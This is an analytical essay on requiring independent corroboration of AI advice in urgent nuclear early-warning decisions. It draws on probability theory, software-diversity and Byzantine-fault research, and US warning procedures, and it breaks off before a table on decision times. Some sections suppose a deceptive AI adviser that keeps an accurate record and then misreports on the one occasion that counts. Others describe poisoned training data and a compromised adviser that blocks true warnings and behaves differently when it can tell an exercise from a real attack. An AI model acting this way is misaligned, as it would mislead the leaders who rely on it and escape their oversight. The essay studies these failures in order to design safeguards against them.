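# Requiring independent corroboration of AI advice in urgent strategic decisions

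## What a corroboration requirement is, and where AI advice enters urgent decisions

Nuclear-armed states use radars and satellites to warn their leaders of a missile attack before the missiles land. In *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. Detecting the launch, gathering commanders on a conference call and sending out orders take up part of that time. The rest is the decision time, which is how long a leader has between receiving adequate evidence of an attack and the last moment to act on it.

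Suppose a satellite detects heat that looks like a salvo of missile launches, and the president is on a call with the commanders. An AI adviser, meaning a system that assesses a situation or recommends an action but does not itself decide, has processed the satellite data, the radar tracks and the week's intelligence, and assesses the attack as real. Nobody on the call has time to recheck how it reached that assessment. The country may lose part of its ability to respond if the adviser is right and the president waits, but acting on a wrong assessment would start a nuclear war.

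A corroboration requirement forbids a specified action until at least two independent channels support it. A channel is the complete path from evidence to a reported judgement, including the sensors, data links, software or model, and any human assessor. If two AI models from different companies read the same satellite feed, their channels are separate only after the feed, so a fault in the satellite affects both.

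The rule is meant to prevent false alarms, which are reports of an attack that does not exist. It also raises the chance of a missed warning, a failure to report a real attack, because one channel that reports nothing can hold up a true report. The United States already accepts this tradeoff for its sensors through dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two sensor types that rely on different physics. An alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It is much less clear whether the same idea works for AI advisers.

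### Four ways an adviser can mislead

A compromised adviser is one whose output is systematically wrong. The cause can be honest error, built-in bias, outside tampering or the adviser's own aims, and a second adviser protects against some of these better than others.

The simplest problem that corroboration can catch is an honest error. Space debris or reflected sunlight can look like a launch, and a database can be out of date. A second adviser can catch the mistake if it uses different evidence or interprets the same evidence differently, but not if the mistake comes from a source both advisers rely on. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses the American strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data in the military's Maven targeting system was the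 likely cause, though Maven's role remains uncertain. If so, a second model using the same data would have had no basis for flagging the error.

A biased adviser errs consistently in one direction. It might, for example, read ambiguous troop movements as hostile more often than the evidence warrants. This worry has some basis. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, lists among its subjects AI systems that are more trigger-happy than humans in simulated war games. A second adviser that doesn't share the bias can expose it, but this will usually take many exercises, because a single disagreement during an alarm could just as well be a one-off mistake by either adviser. If both advisers share the bias, their agreement will look like confirmation.

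Tampering can also corrupt AI advice. The hypothetical crisis in Hays's study opens with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data by planting false examples in it. A second adviser exposes this as long as the attacker has reached only one of the two. But an attacker can also mislead advisers without tampering with them directly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects adversaries to use fabricated video of leaders, or floods of tailored disinformation, to distort the indicators on which strategic warning relies. Every adviser that uses those indicators would then receive the same false information.

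An AI adviser could also have aims of its own, though in nuclear command this case is still hypothetical. Training has left such an adviser pursuing something other than accurate reporting, and it misreports when that serves its aim. The result could be a missed warning as easily as a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop at which some participants worried about autonomous agents taking over the system, and one suggestion was that an agent might prevent a launch. A good track record is decent evidence against error and bias but poor evidence against deception, because a deceptive adviser could report accurately for years and mislead on the one occasion that counts. Tampering that stays dormant until some trigger appears poses the same problem. A second adviser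 could still expose the deception, provided that it does not share the aim and the two cannot coordinate.

In each of these cases, the second adviser disagrees with the first, and the disagreement does not show the leader which one is wrong. A corroboration requirement handles this by setting in advance the rule that the leader will not act unless the advisers agree. That rule is sensible for launching missiles, which cannot be recalled, but bad for putting bombers on alert or moving the president to safety, where a mistake does little harm and a delay might do a great deal. The requirement therefore has to specify which action it covers.

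### What AI does in nuclear command now

Specialists disagree about whether nuclear command systems use AI at all, and much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report, the United States already uses "classic" AI, meaning software that follows programmed rules, to merge early-warning data from several command centres. The report adds that the country is likely exploring machine learning, and that its plans for generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and Claude, are unclear. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote three months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two statements are compatible if he does not count decades-old rule-following software as AI.

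Sorting sensor data is the best-documented use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based missile-warning programs that identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data sat in separate systems and nobody saw all of it together.

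Merging sensor data helps operators assess threats faster, but it can also make the channels less independent. If a radar and a satellite feed the same merging program, and the operator sees only the merged picture, the two sensors no longer provide two fully separate paths, because a fault in the program can distort the data from both.

The basic arrangement is much the same in late 2026. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated and says AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information.

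The evidence on using AI to summarise intelligence is vaguer. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing systems "could be and often are" used to analyse communications, and that they can scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They do not establish how much of this analysis is used in nuclear warning.

Drafting options is the use closest to the president's decision. According to Saltini and colleagues, software at US command centres already lays out options and their consequences under time pressure. They expect future AI versions to recommend courses of action within moments, while a human commander still makes the final decision. They also judge it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, but their argument for this is thin. It relies on official statements of intent and on the work that OpenAI and Anthropic do with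 the US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agencies, and a research partnership with a laboratory is very different from using a model in a warning centre.

Official statements clearly point toward greater use of AI. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI directly. In January 2026, Hays found that Strategic Command was exploring such uses, but found no explicit US decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way and the safety frameworks for it as missing.

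According to these accounts, rule-based software already sorts sensor data. Machine help with options is a stated plan, and some older software for it is already in place. A language model could brief a president during an alert, but there is no public evidence of this.

### What the human-control pledges cover

Governments have so far responded to the risk mainly by promising that humans will decide. The US made this promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits it to keeping a human "in the loop" for everything critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that defence officials found the idea odd when he first raised it. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later in 2022.

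In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says this statement is shorter and narrower than the American one. It consists of one sentence that appears in both governments' accounts of the meeting, and he would not call it an agreement. Shanahan describes it as nonbinding. He also notes that the State Department's draft declaration on military AI contained a passage on human control of nuclear weapons that the published version omits. Of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia have now made some such promise. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop found no shared understanding of what the promise means in practice.

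All of these pledges specify who decides, but none ensures that what that person has been told is true. The American wording comes closest, because it covers actions critical to "informing" the decision as well as executing it. However, it requires only that humans take part, and humans involved at every stage can still pass on a false report.

Something very similar seems to have happened outside nuclear command in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the Iran war. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI and had misidentified the cargo. Forces prepared to board the ship, and according to Keating's account of the story,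 military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. One source thought the episode "almost started a war".

The story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and it does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the mistake came to light. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a second adviser would have caught the mistake. But plenty of humans were in the loop. Keating reads the incident as a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of checking other available evidence.

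Shanahan worries most about this indirect route, because AI used in ordinary intelligence work can shape what a leader believes during a nuclear crisis without the leader knowing that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This route is already in use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system in the Iran war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A corroboration requirement could be one such safeguard, since it sets a condition on the evidence as well as on the person deciding.

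### Facts and recommendations

Such a rule must also specify what the channels have to agree on. Different kinds of instruments can check a factual claim such as "Missiles are flying," whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. They can't confirm a recommendation such as "Retaliate now," because it depends on that fact, on forecasts of what the enemy will do next, and on how much weight the leader gives to different disasters.

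After an attack is confirmed, a country must still decide how to respond. Hays describes three broad options: launch before any weapons land, launch after the first detonations, or ride out the whole strike and then choose. The United States deliberately does not disclose which it would prefer.

Counting recommendations does not show whether advisers agree about the facts. Suppose two advisers both recommend launching. One puts the chance of a real attack at 70% and recommends a launch at anything above 60%. The other puts the chance at 97% and recommends a launch only above 95%. Their advice would count as full agreement, even though their estimates are far apart and a 70% chance falls well below the second adviser's threshold. If both instead put the chance at 70% and kept their thresholds, they would give opposite advice despite reading the evidence the same way.

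Whether sources agree on a recommendation therefore doesn't reliably show whether they agree about what is happening. The workshop participants made a related distinction when they rated AI as fairly low-risk in early warning and riskier in planning, targeting and decision support. They were most comfortable where people can check an output against real data, and least comfortable where the output is used for a rapid decision and nobody can check it in time.

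Hays proposes three fully independent AI systems for nuclear command, one in daily use and two held in isolation, to supply "cross-checked recommendations" during a heightened alert. On the reasoning above, it is more useful to cross-check the systems' assessments of the attack, before any recommendation. Each system would report separately whether missiles are in flight, how many, from where, and on what evidence. How to respond would be a separate question, and agreement on a response would not count as further proof of the attack.

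## What probability theory says agreement is worth

Suppose two advisers each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases where no attack is under way. If a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, the rates multiply, and both will raise a false alarm in only 0.01% of those cases. Advisers that watch the same sky and learned from similar data will rarely meet that condition, and even a modest departure from it removes most of the reduction in joint false alarms.

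### How often two channels make the same mistake

A false agreement happens when two channels accept the same false claim, here the claim that an attack is under way. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the frequency of false agreements depends only on each channel's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

The formula takes a few lines to derive. For every quiet case, score a channel 1 if it raises a false alarm and 0 if it does not. A channel with false-alarm rate p then has an average score of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Now take two channels with rates p₁ and p₂. If their errors had no link, both would err in p₁p₂ of quiet cases. The error correlation, r, is the amount by which the true joint rate exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It is 0 when the errors have no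 link, and 1 when two equally accurate channels always err together. Rearranging the definition gives:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 1% and r at 0, the result is 0.01%. With r at 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.99%, or about 0.30%, for a total of about 0.31%. The second adviser therefore cuts false alarms roughly threefold, rather than the hundredfold expected if the advisers' errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between about 0.25 and 0.4 for pairs of language models, so 0.3 is not a pessimistic assumption.

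When one adviser raises a false alarm, there is a 1% chance that the other has made the same mistake if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the chance is 31%.

False agreement can be no more frequent than the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two channels cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of channels that err 10% and 5% of the time. Independent errors would produce false agreement in 0.5% of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. So testing each adviser separately, however thoroughly, can leave a tenfold uncertainty about how often the pair falsely agrees. Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of the better channel's errors that the other channel exposes by disagreeing, which in the running example is 99% with independent errors and 69% at r = 0.3.

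Choosing a second adviser that differs more from the first can backfire if the new adviser is also worse. Suppose a replacement halves the correlation to 0.15 but raises false alarms in 5% of quiet cases instead of 1%. False agreement then rises from 0.31% to 0.38%.

### How much to believe an alarm

A leader needs to know how likely it is that the attack is real, given the alarms, which is slightly different from the false-agreement rate. Bayes' rule calculates this by combining the alarms with the prior, the probability of an attack before any alarm. As an illustration, suppose the prior is 1 in 100,000 and each adviser detects 95% of real attacks, with independent misses. The pattern holds whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

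Among 100,000 cases, there is on average one real attack. A single adviser will probably detect it but will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 0.1%. Two advisers with independent errors will agree on about 10 false alarms, and will both detect the real attack about 90% of the time. When they both raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is therefore about 8%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will agree on about 307 false alarms, and that chance falls to 0.3%.

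One alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. A second alarm multiplies them by 95 again if it is independent of the first, but by only about 3 if the two are correlated.

Even two independent alarms leave a 92% chance that no attack is happening. That figure depends heavily on the prior, which changes with the political situation. In a crisis so severe that the prior is 1 in 100, a single alarm puts the chance of a real attack at 49%, two independent alarms put it at 99%, and two correlated alarms put it at 75%. This is a reason to ask for less corroboration when tension is high, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe a crisis rule under which one sensor system is enough. But mistaking correlated advisers for independent ones also does the most damage in a crisis, because the leader will feel 99% sure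 of an attack when the evidence supports only 75%.

### The price in missed warnings

If two advisers each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both detect an attack 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the time. Requiring them to agree therefore raises the share of missed attacks from 5% to 9.75%.

Correlation between the advisers' misses slightly lowers their combined miss rate. If that correlation is also 0.3, the advisers tend to miss the same attacks, and the combined rate is 8.3%. If the two advisers always behave identically, requiring them to agree has no effect on missed attacks or false alarms.

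For precautions such as moving the president to safety, a government can instead act when either adviser warns. If the advisers' errors are independent, this rule misses only 0.25% of attacks but produces false alarms in 1.99% of cases without an attack. A government can use this rule for precautions and still require both advisers to agree before a launch.

A third adviser allows a majority vote. If errors are independent, two-of-three voting gives false alarms in 0.03% of quiet cases and misses 0.73% of attacks. It beats a single adviser on both counts, which no rule with two advisers can do. Its false-alarm rate is still three times that of two-of-two, because three pairs can agree on a mistake instead of one. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found the same ratio for computer systems that shut down a plant, where a voting triple can be up to three times as likely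 to fail dangerously as a pair that shuts the plant down on any disagreement. The pair has this advantage only where there is a safe default. Not launching is a reasonable default for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, but much less so otherwise.

Correlated errors also make the vote less reliable, but r alone does not determine by how much. If every pair of advisers has an error correlation of 0.3, the false-alarm rate under two-of-three voting is between 0.31% and 0.92%, depending on how often all three err together. The upper end is barely better than the rate for one adviser.

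### What one compromised adviser can do

So far every adviser has been honest but fallible. Now suppose one of them is compromised and reports whatever will do the most harm.

If both advisers must report an attack before the country acts, a dishonest adviser cannot trigger action alone. The most it can do to cause a false alarm is report an attack every time or, more cleverly, confirm whatever the honest adviser reports. Action then depends on the honest adviser, and the false-alarm rate returns to 1%. The country loses the benefit of the second adviser but is no worse off than it was with one.

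Blocking a true warning is far easier. If the compromised adviser never reports an attack, the two advisers never agree on one, and every true warning fails the corroboration requirement. An enemy planning a real first strike would want this. The sabotage is also hard to notice because attacks are rare. At a prior of 1 in 100,000, an adviser that never reports an attack is right 99.999% of the time, a better record than any uncompromised adviser in the example. Exercises with simulated attacks could expose the sabotage, unless the adviser can tell an exercise from a real attack.

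Under a two-of-three rule, a compromised adviser can neither trigger nor block action alone, but it can still make both kinds of error more common. If it always reports an attack, a false alarm from either honest adviser is enough to trigger action. If it never reports one, action requires both honest advisers to detect the attack. The table gives the worst case for each rule, assuming the honest advisers' errors are independent.

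| Rule | False alarms, all honest | Missed warnings, all honest | False alarms, one compromised | Missed warnings, one compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-of-two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 1% | 100% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 1.99% | 9.75% |

With one member compromised, a two-of-three rule produces twice as many false alarms as a two-of-two rule. A government that fears an accidental war above all might therefore prefer two advisers and accept that either one can veto, while a government that also fears a disarming strike would want a third. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, describe a less obvious danger in such voting systems. An attacker can disable one of three channels and wait for another to fail by accident, because no redundancy remains to absorb the second failure.

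The table extends to larger panels. If m advisers may be compromised, requiring m + 1 advisers to agree ensures that at least one honest adviser supports any action taken. To stop compromised advisers from blocking action, there must also be m + 1 honest advisers. The panel therefore needs at least 2m + 1 members, which is three for one compromised adviser and five for two. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for an attacker to control the outcome but also harder to reach any decision. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) leave this tradeoff to the designer.

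### When three members are too few

A result in computer science seems to contradict this count. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, so a group with one traitor needs at least four.

The two counts differ because they apply to different problems. A simple vote works when one leader hears every adviser directly. The generals' problem arises when several recipients must reach the same decision and a traitor can tell them different things.

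Suppose three advisers, one of them compromised, report to two command posts. One honest adviser mistakenly reports an attack, and the other reports none. The compromised adviser tells the first post "attack" and the second "no attack". The first post counts two votes to one for an attack, while the second counts two to one against. Both posts have followed the rule correctly, but they are about to give opposite orders.

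Having the posts compare the reports they received doesn't solve this problem if a post may itself be compromised. Suppose there is one adviser and two posts, and any one of the three could be the traitor. Post 1 hears "attack" from the adviser, then hears from Post 2 that the adviser told it "no attack". Either Post 2 is lying or the adviser gave the two posts different reports. Post 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to respond the same way. Since it must follow an honest adviser, it has to accept "attack". By the same reasoning, Post 2 has to accept "no attack" if the adviser told it that. The posts therefore reach different conclusions when the adviser is the traitor and gives them different reports.

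Adding a third post solves the problem. Each post tells the other two what the adviser told it, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one post lies, each honest post still has two true copies and one false one. If the adviser lies, the three honest posts end up with the same three values and so reach the same conclusion, whatever it is.

Unforgeable signatures remove the need for the extra member, so three participants are enough. If the adviser signs its reports, the posts can exchange the signed originals, and two contradictory reports with the same signature reveal the traitor. Both methods take time, because each additional traitor the group must tolerate adds another round of relayed messages, and every member needs a deadline after which it treats a message as missing. Computers can do this much faster than people on a conference call.

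A single leader with a secure line to each adviser does not need Lamport and colleagues' method for reaching agreement. They point out that, where the method is needed, it guarantees only that everyone uses the same input, even if that input is meaningless. They therefore recommend redundant radars as well as redundant computing sites for missile defence.

### Why separately built systems fail together

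The formula for false agreement takes r as given. It does not explain why two advisers' errors would be correlated if different companies built them and the teams never spoke.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, answered this for computer programs. Engineers at the time hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. The model gives every input a difficulty, which is the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work in complete isolation, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

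chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So isolating the teams is not enough to make their programs fail independently. If one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

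The running example fits this model closely. Suppose that in 29 out of 30 quiet cases, no adviser ever raises a false alarm. The remaining case is hard, perhaps because sunlight reflects off high cloud near a known missile field, and each adviser has an independent 30% chance of misreading it. Each adviser's overall false-alarm rate is then 1%. Both advisers are wrong in 9% of the hard cases, so false agreement occurs in 0.3% of all quiet cases, and the correlation is 0.29. A small group of hard cases is therefore enough to produce nearly all the correlation assumed earlier, even with no copying between advisers and no attacker.

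Two-of-three voting doesn't solve the problem. At least two of the three advisers are wrong in 21.6% of the hard cases, which gives an overall false-alarm rate of 0.72%.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a larger example with an assumed spread of difficulty. The average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence assumption predicted a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Bringing failures below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five predicted under independence.

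Majority voting can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose one quiet case in 60 misleads 60% of advisers, and the rest mislead none. A single adviser then has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Requiring two of three advisers to agree raises it to 1.08%, and the rate under majority voting climbs towards 1.67% as the panel grows. This happens because most advisers are wrong on the misleading cases, so a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. Requiring two of two to agree can never add false alarms, because the second adviser can only veto the first. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), prove that aggregation methods can reverse the correct verdict if they wrongly treat AI judges as independent, and that when the judges share a hidden influence, the resulting loss does not disappear as the panel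 grows.

The model is difficult to apply in practice because measuring how hard an input is would require many separately built programs, and a real project has two or three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that its results are averages over all the systems that might have been built. These averages show that pairs generally beat single programs, but not how well the particular pair a country has installed will perform, so someone still has to test those two programs together.

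### What deliberate differences can add

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that what is hard for one team is equally hard for every other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. When teams must use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the equation becomes a covariance between the two patterns. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

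The advisers that each find one quiet case in 30 hard could have different hard cases if one read infrared images and the other read radar tracks. If they shared no hard cases, they would never raise a false alarm together. If half of each adviser's hard cases were also hard for the other, they would falsely agree in 0.15% of quiet cases. That is half the rate for advisers with identical hard cases, but 15 times the rate for independent advisers. Much of the benefit depends on removing the last few shared cases, which are presumably also the ones that nobody has thought of.

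Opposite biases can achieve the same effect. Bishop describes two programs whose faults never coincided because one always failed by outputting a 1 and the other by outputting a 0. Similarly, an adviser that errs only towards alarm and another that errs only towards calm would never agree on a false alarm. But requiring them to agree would also block some true warnings, because the second adviser would sometimes miss a real threat.

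Littlewood and colleagues think that different methods will always differ somewhat in what they find hard, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's result the pessimistic extreme. But they see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They also caution that using different physical sensors does not guarantee independent errors in the software that interprets the readings. This applies directly to AI advisers that interpret separate radar and satellite feeds.

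The case for diversity is weaker still for majority votes, where Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods. For example, suppose that debris, reflected sunlight and foreign test launches each account for 0.5% of quiet cases. One adviser always misreads debris and sunlight, another sunlight and test launches, and the third test launches and debris. Each is wrong 1% of the time, and no two have the same weaknesses. But two of the three advisers misread each type of case, so the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% for three identical copies of any one adviser.

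### An attacker who chooses the moment

Every rate so far is an average over cases that arise by chance. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the advisers were wrong in 1% of the quiet cases that nature and ordinary human activity produced, but an attacker can choose which case the advisers see.

In the example with one hard case in 30, an attacker who knows what makes a case hard can stage one deliberately. The two advisers then agree on a false alarm 9% of the time, thirty times the average rate. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds an input that misleads both advisers every time is certain to succeed, even though the published error rates and the measured correlation are unchanged. That input could be so rare in ordinary operation that no test included it. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security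 Engineering by Ross Anderson*, borrows a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham to distinguish security engineers, who program "Satan's computer", from reliability engineers, who program Murphy's, which fails at random.

The attacker also chooses the timing. Two staged alarms might not convince anyone on a quiet day. But in a crisis, when the prior probability of a real threat is 1 in 100, a leader who believes the advisers are independent will conclude from the same two alarms that the threat is 99% likely to be real.

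Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the defender remains uncertain about what the attacker will do. For two intrusion detectors on a computer network, they use the same covariance equation as Littlewood and Miller, with attacks in place of program inputs. The attacker now controls how likely each type of attack is, so an average over past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. They recommend measuring how well each detector performs against each category of attack and under each set of conditions, then choosing a pair whose weaknesses do not overlap. For AI advisers, that would mean replacing one overall rate of false agreement with a separate rate for each type of attack, such as faking a radar track or flooding the intelligence reports. Such tests can cover only the categories that the testers think of, and Littlewood and Strigini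 concede that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments.

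## What early-warning rules demand before an attack is believed

Probability theory can show how much a second channel helps, but not whether the people responsible for nuclear weapons have been willing to wait for one. Military commands have had to decide whether to wait since they first built missile-warning systems, and their written procedures are evidence of what they decided.

### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

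A satellite can detect a ballistic missile shortly after launch from the infrared light of its burning engine, and a ground radar can detect it several minutes later from radio waves reflected off its body. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), called this pairing of sensors "a fundamental and critical design feature" of American missile warning.

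Satellites and radars have mostly different weaknesses. Sunlight reflected off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In Littlewood and Miller's model, a second channel helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first.

Some false alarms still get through. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's paper for the RAND Corporation, notes that faults can occur outside the sensors, as when a faulty computer chip caused an American alarm in 1980. People can also misinterpret a launch that both sensors have correctly detected. If the United States fired an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, Russian satellites and radars would both detect the missile but could not identify what it was carrying.

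According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, two independent sources using different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation" and make an assessment as credible as possible. The assessment combines sensor data with the judgement of NORAD's commander. This wording does not forbid a president to act on one sensor. On the public record, the American rule, known as dual phenomenology, is a standard for what commanders treat as confirmed, but it does not require corroboration before a launch.

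### From duty officers to the president

Hart and Goldwater describe how an American missile warning moves up through three conference calls. When a sensor detects a possible missile, duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join a threat assessment conference. They try to establish what the threat is, and can order steps that help forces survive. If the threat persists, the president joins them in a missile attack conference.

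Very few warnings reach the higher levels of review. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,850 display conferences, or about seven a day. Most were routine, and only 147 dealt with a possible threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for the period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) turn these steps into a model of how a false alarm could start a war. In the model, a warning from one sensor system is enough for a display conference, but a second system must corroborate it before a threat assessment conference. NORAD then declares high or low confidence. In the appendix, they add that high confidence normally requires confirmation from more than one separate radar, and that only a high-confidence assessment leads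 to the call with the president. In quiet times, then, a president would usually hear of an attack only after a satellite and two radars had detected it.

Contrary to the model, at least three of the four threat assessment conferences began without agreement between sensor types. One began after a single radar detected a falling rocket body, and the other two began because of false data in NORAD's own computer and communications equipment. The second step therefore depended at least as much on human judgement as on corroboration.

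The ladder also requires less evidence where a mistake would be easy to undo. In 1980 the commander of the bomber force could send crews to their aircraft on an early warning, without waiting for the president. Hart and Goldwater defended this because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines does not send them to war.

Everyone consulted thought that the job of judging whether a nuclear war had begun should stay separate from the job of fighting it, although little or no formal study of the question was found. An AI adviser that both assessed an attack and recommended a response would combine the two jobs.

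### A strict standard and a fast one

The most detailed public rules are in SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction on missile warning that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a partly redacted copy in 2018. Its director, Peter Hayes, goes through the text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (2026). (He is not the Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, but Hayes thinks the main features of the design still hold.

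The instruction leaves "little room for error" in strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear weapons. The information must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. The standard is looser for theatre warning, which alerts forces abroad to shorter-range missiles. These missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders adopted "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed.

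Both standards make sense given the consequences of a mistake. A false theatre alarm may send soldiers into shelters for nothing, while a false strategic alarm could contribute to a nuclear war.

But the two systems share satellites and a ground station, so Hayes warns that one fault could affect both. They also rely on someone putting each missile in the right category. The instruction requires operators to correct "mistyping", which includes reporting a theatre missile as a different class of event. Satellites may see hundreds of missiles on a day of heavy fighting, compared with six to 20 during a quiet shift. If an AI system did the sorting, it would in effect decide how much evidence each alarm needed.

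Other rules prevent a single detection from being mistaken for two. Sensor data reaches the warning centre by a fast route and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives. An operator who reports one missile under two track numbers must cancel one of them. Two AI summaries of the same intercepted message would create the same problem, but a program that looks for identical messages would miss the duplication because the summaries would be worded differently.

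Some safeguards provide less corroboration than their names suggest. Under "two-action release", an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before a missile report goes out. This can stop a report from being sent by accident, but it doesn't check whether the operator is mistaken, because the same person takes both actions. A site commander may reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis or in wartime.

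"Stereo coverage" is a similar case. For the theatre system's satellites to get the top rating, two of them must be able to see every part of an area of interest from different angles. That helps locate a missile, but both satellites use infrared, so the same kind of heat source could mislead both at once.

Even dual phenomenology has gaps in coverage. The instruction rates an infrared or radar system "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. A real missile launched from the uncovered part might never get a second confirmation.

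Strategic Command evidently understood the tradeoff between detecting events and sending out false reports. The instruction describes the balance as adjustable and states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the instruction's repeated demand for "unambiguous" information. Real warning data is usually degraded, and he thinks procedures that assume otherwise will often mislead the people who use them.

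### What the second sensor costs in minutes

Waiting for a radar uses up decision time. Barrett and colleagues compare a launch-on-warning policy, which needs evidence from either satellites or radars, with a launch-under-attack policy, which needs evidence from both. (Usage varies; the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents.) The table gives the decision times from Barrett and colleagues' appendix in minutes, with the best guess first and the range in brackets.

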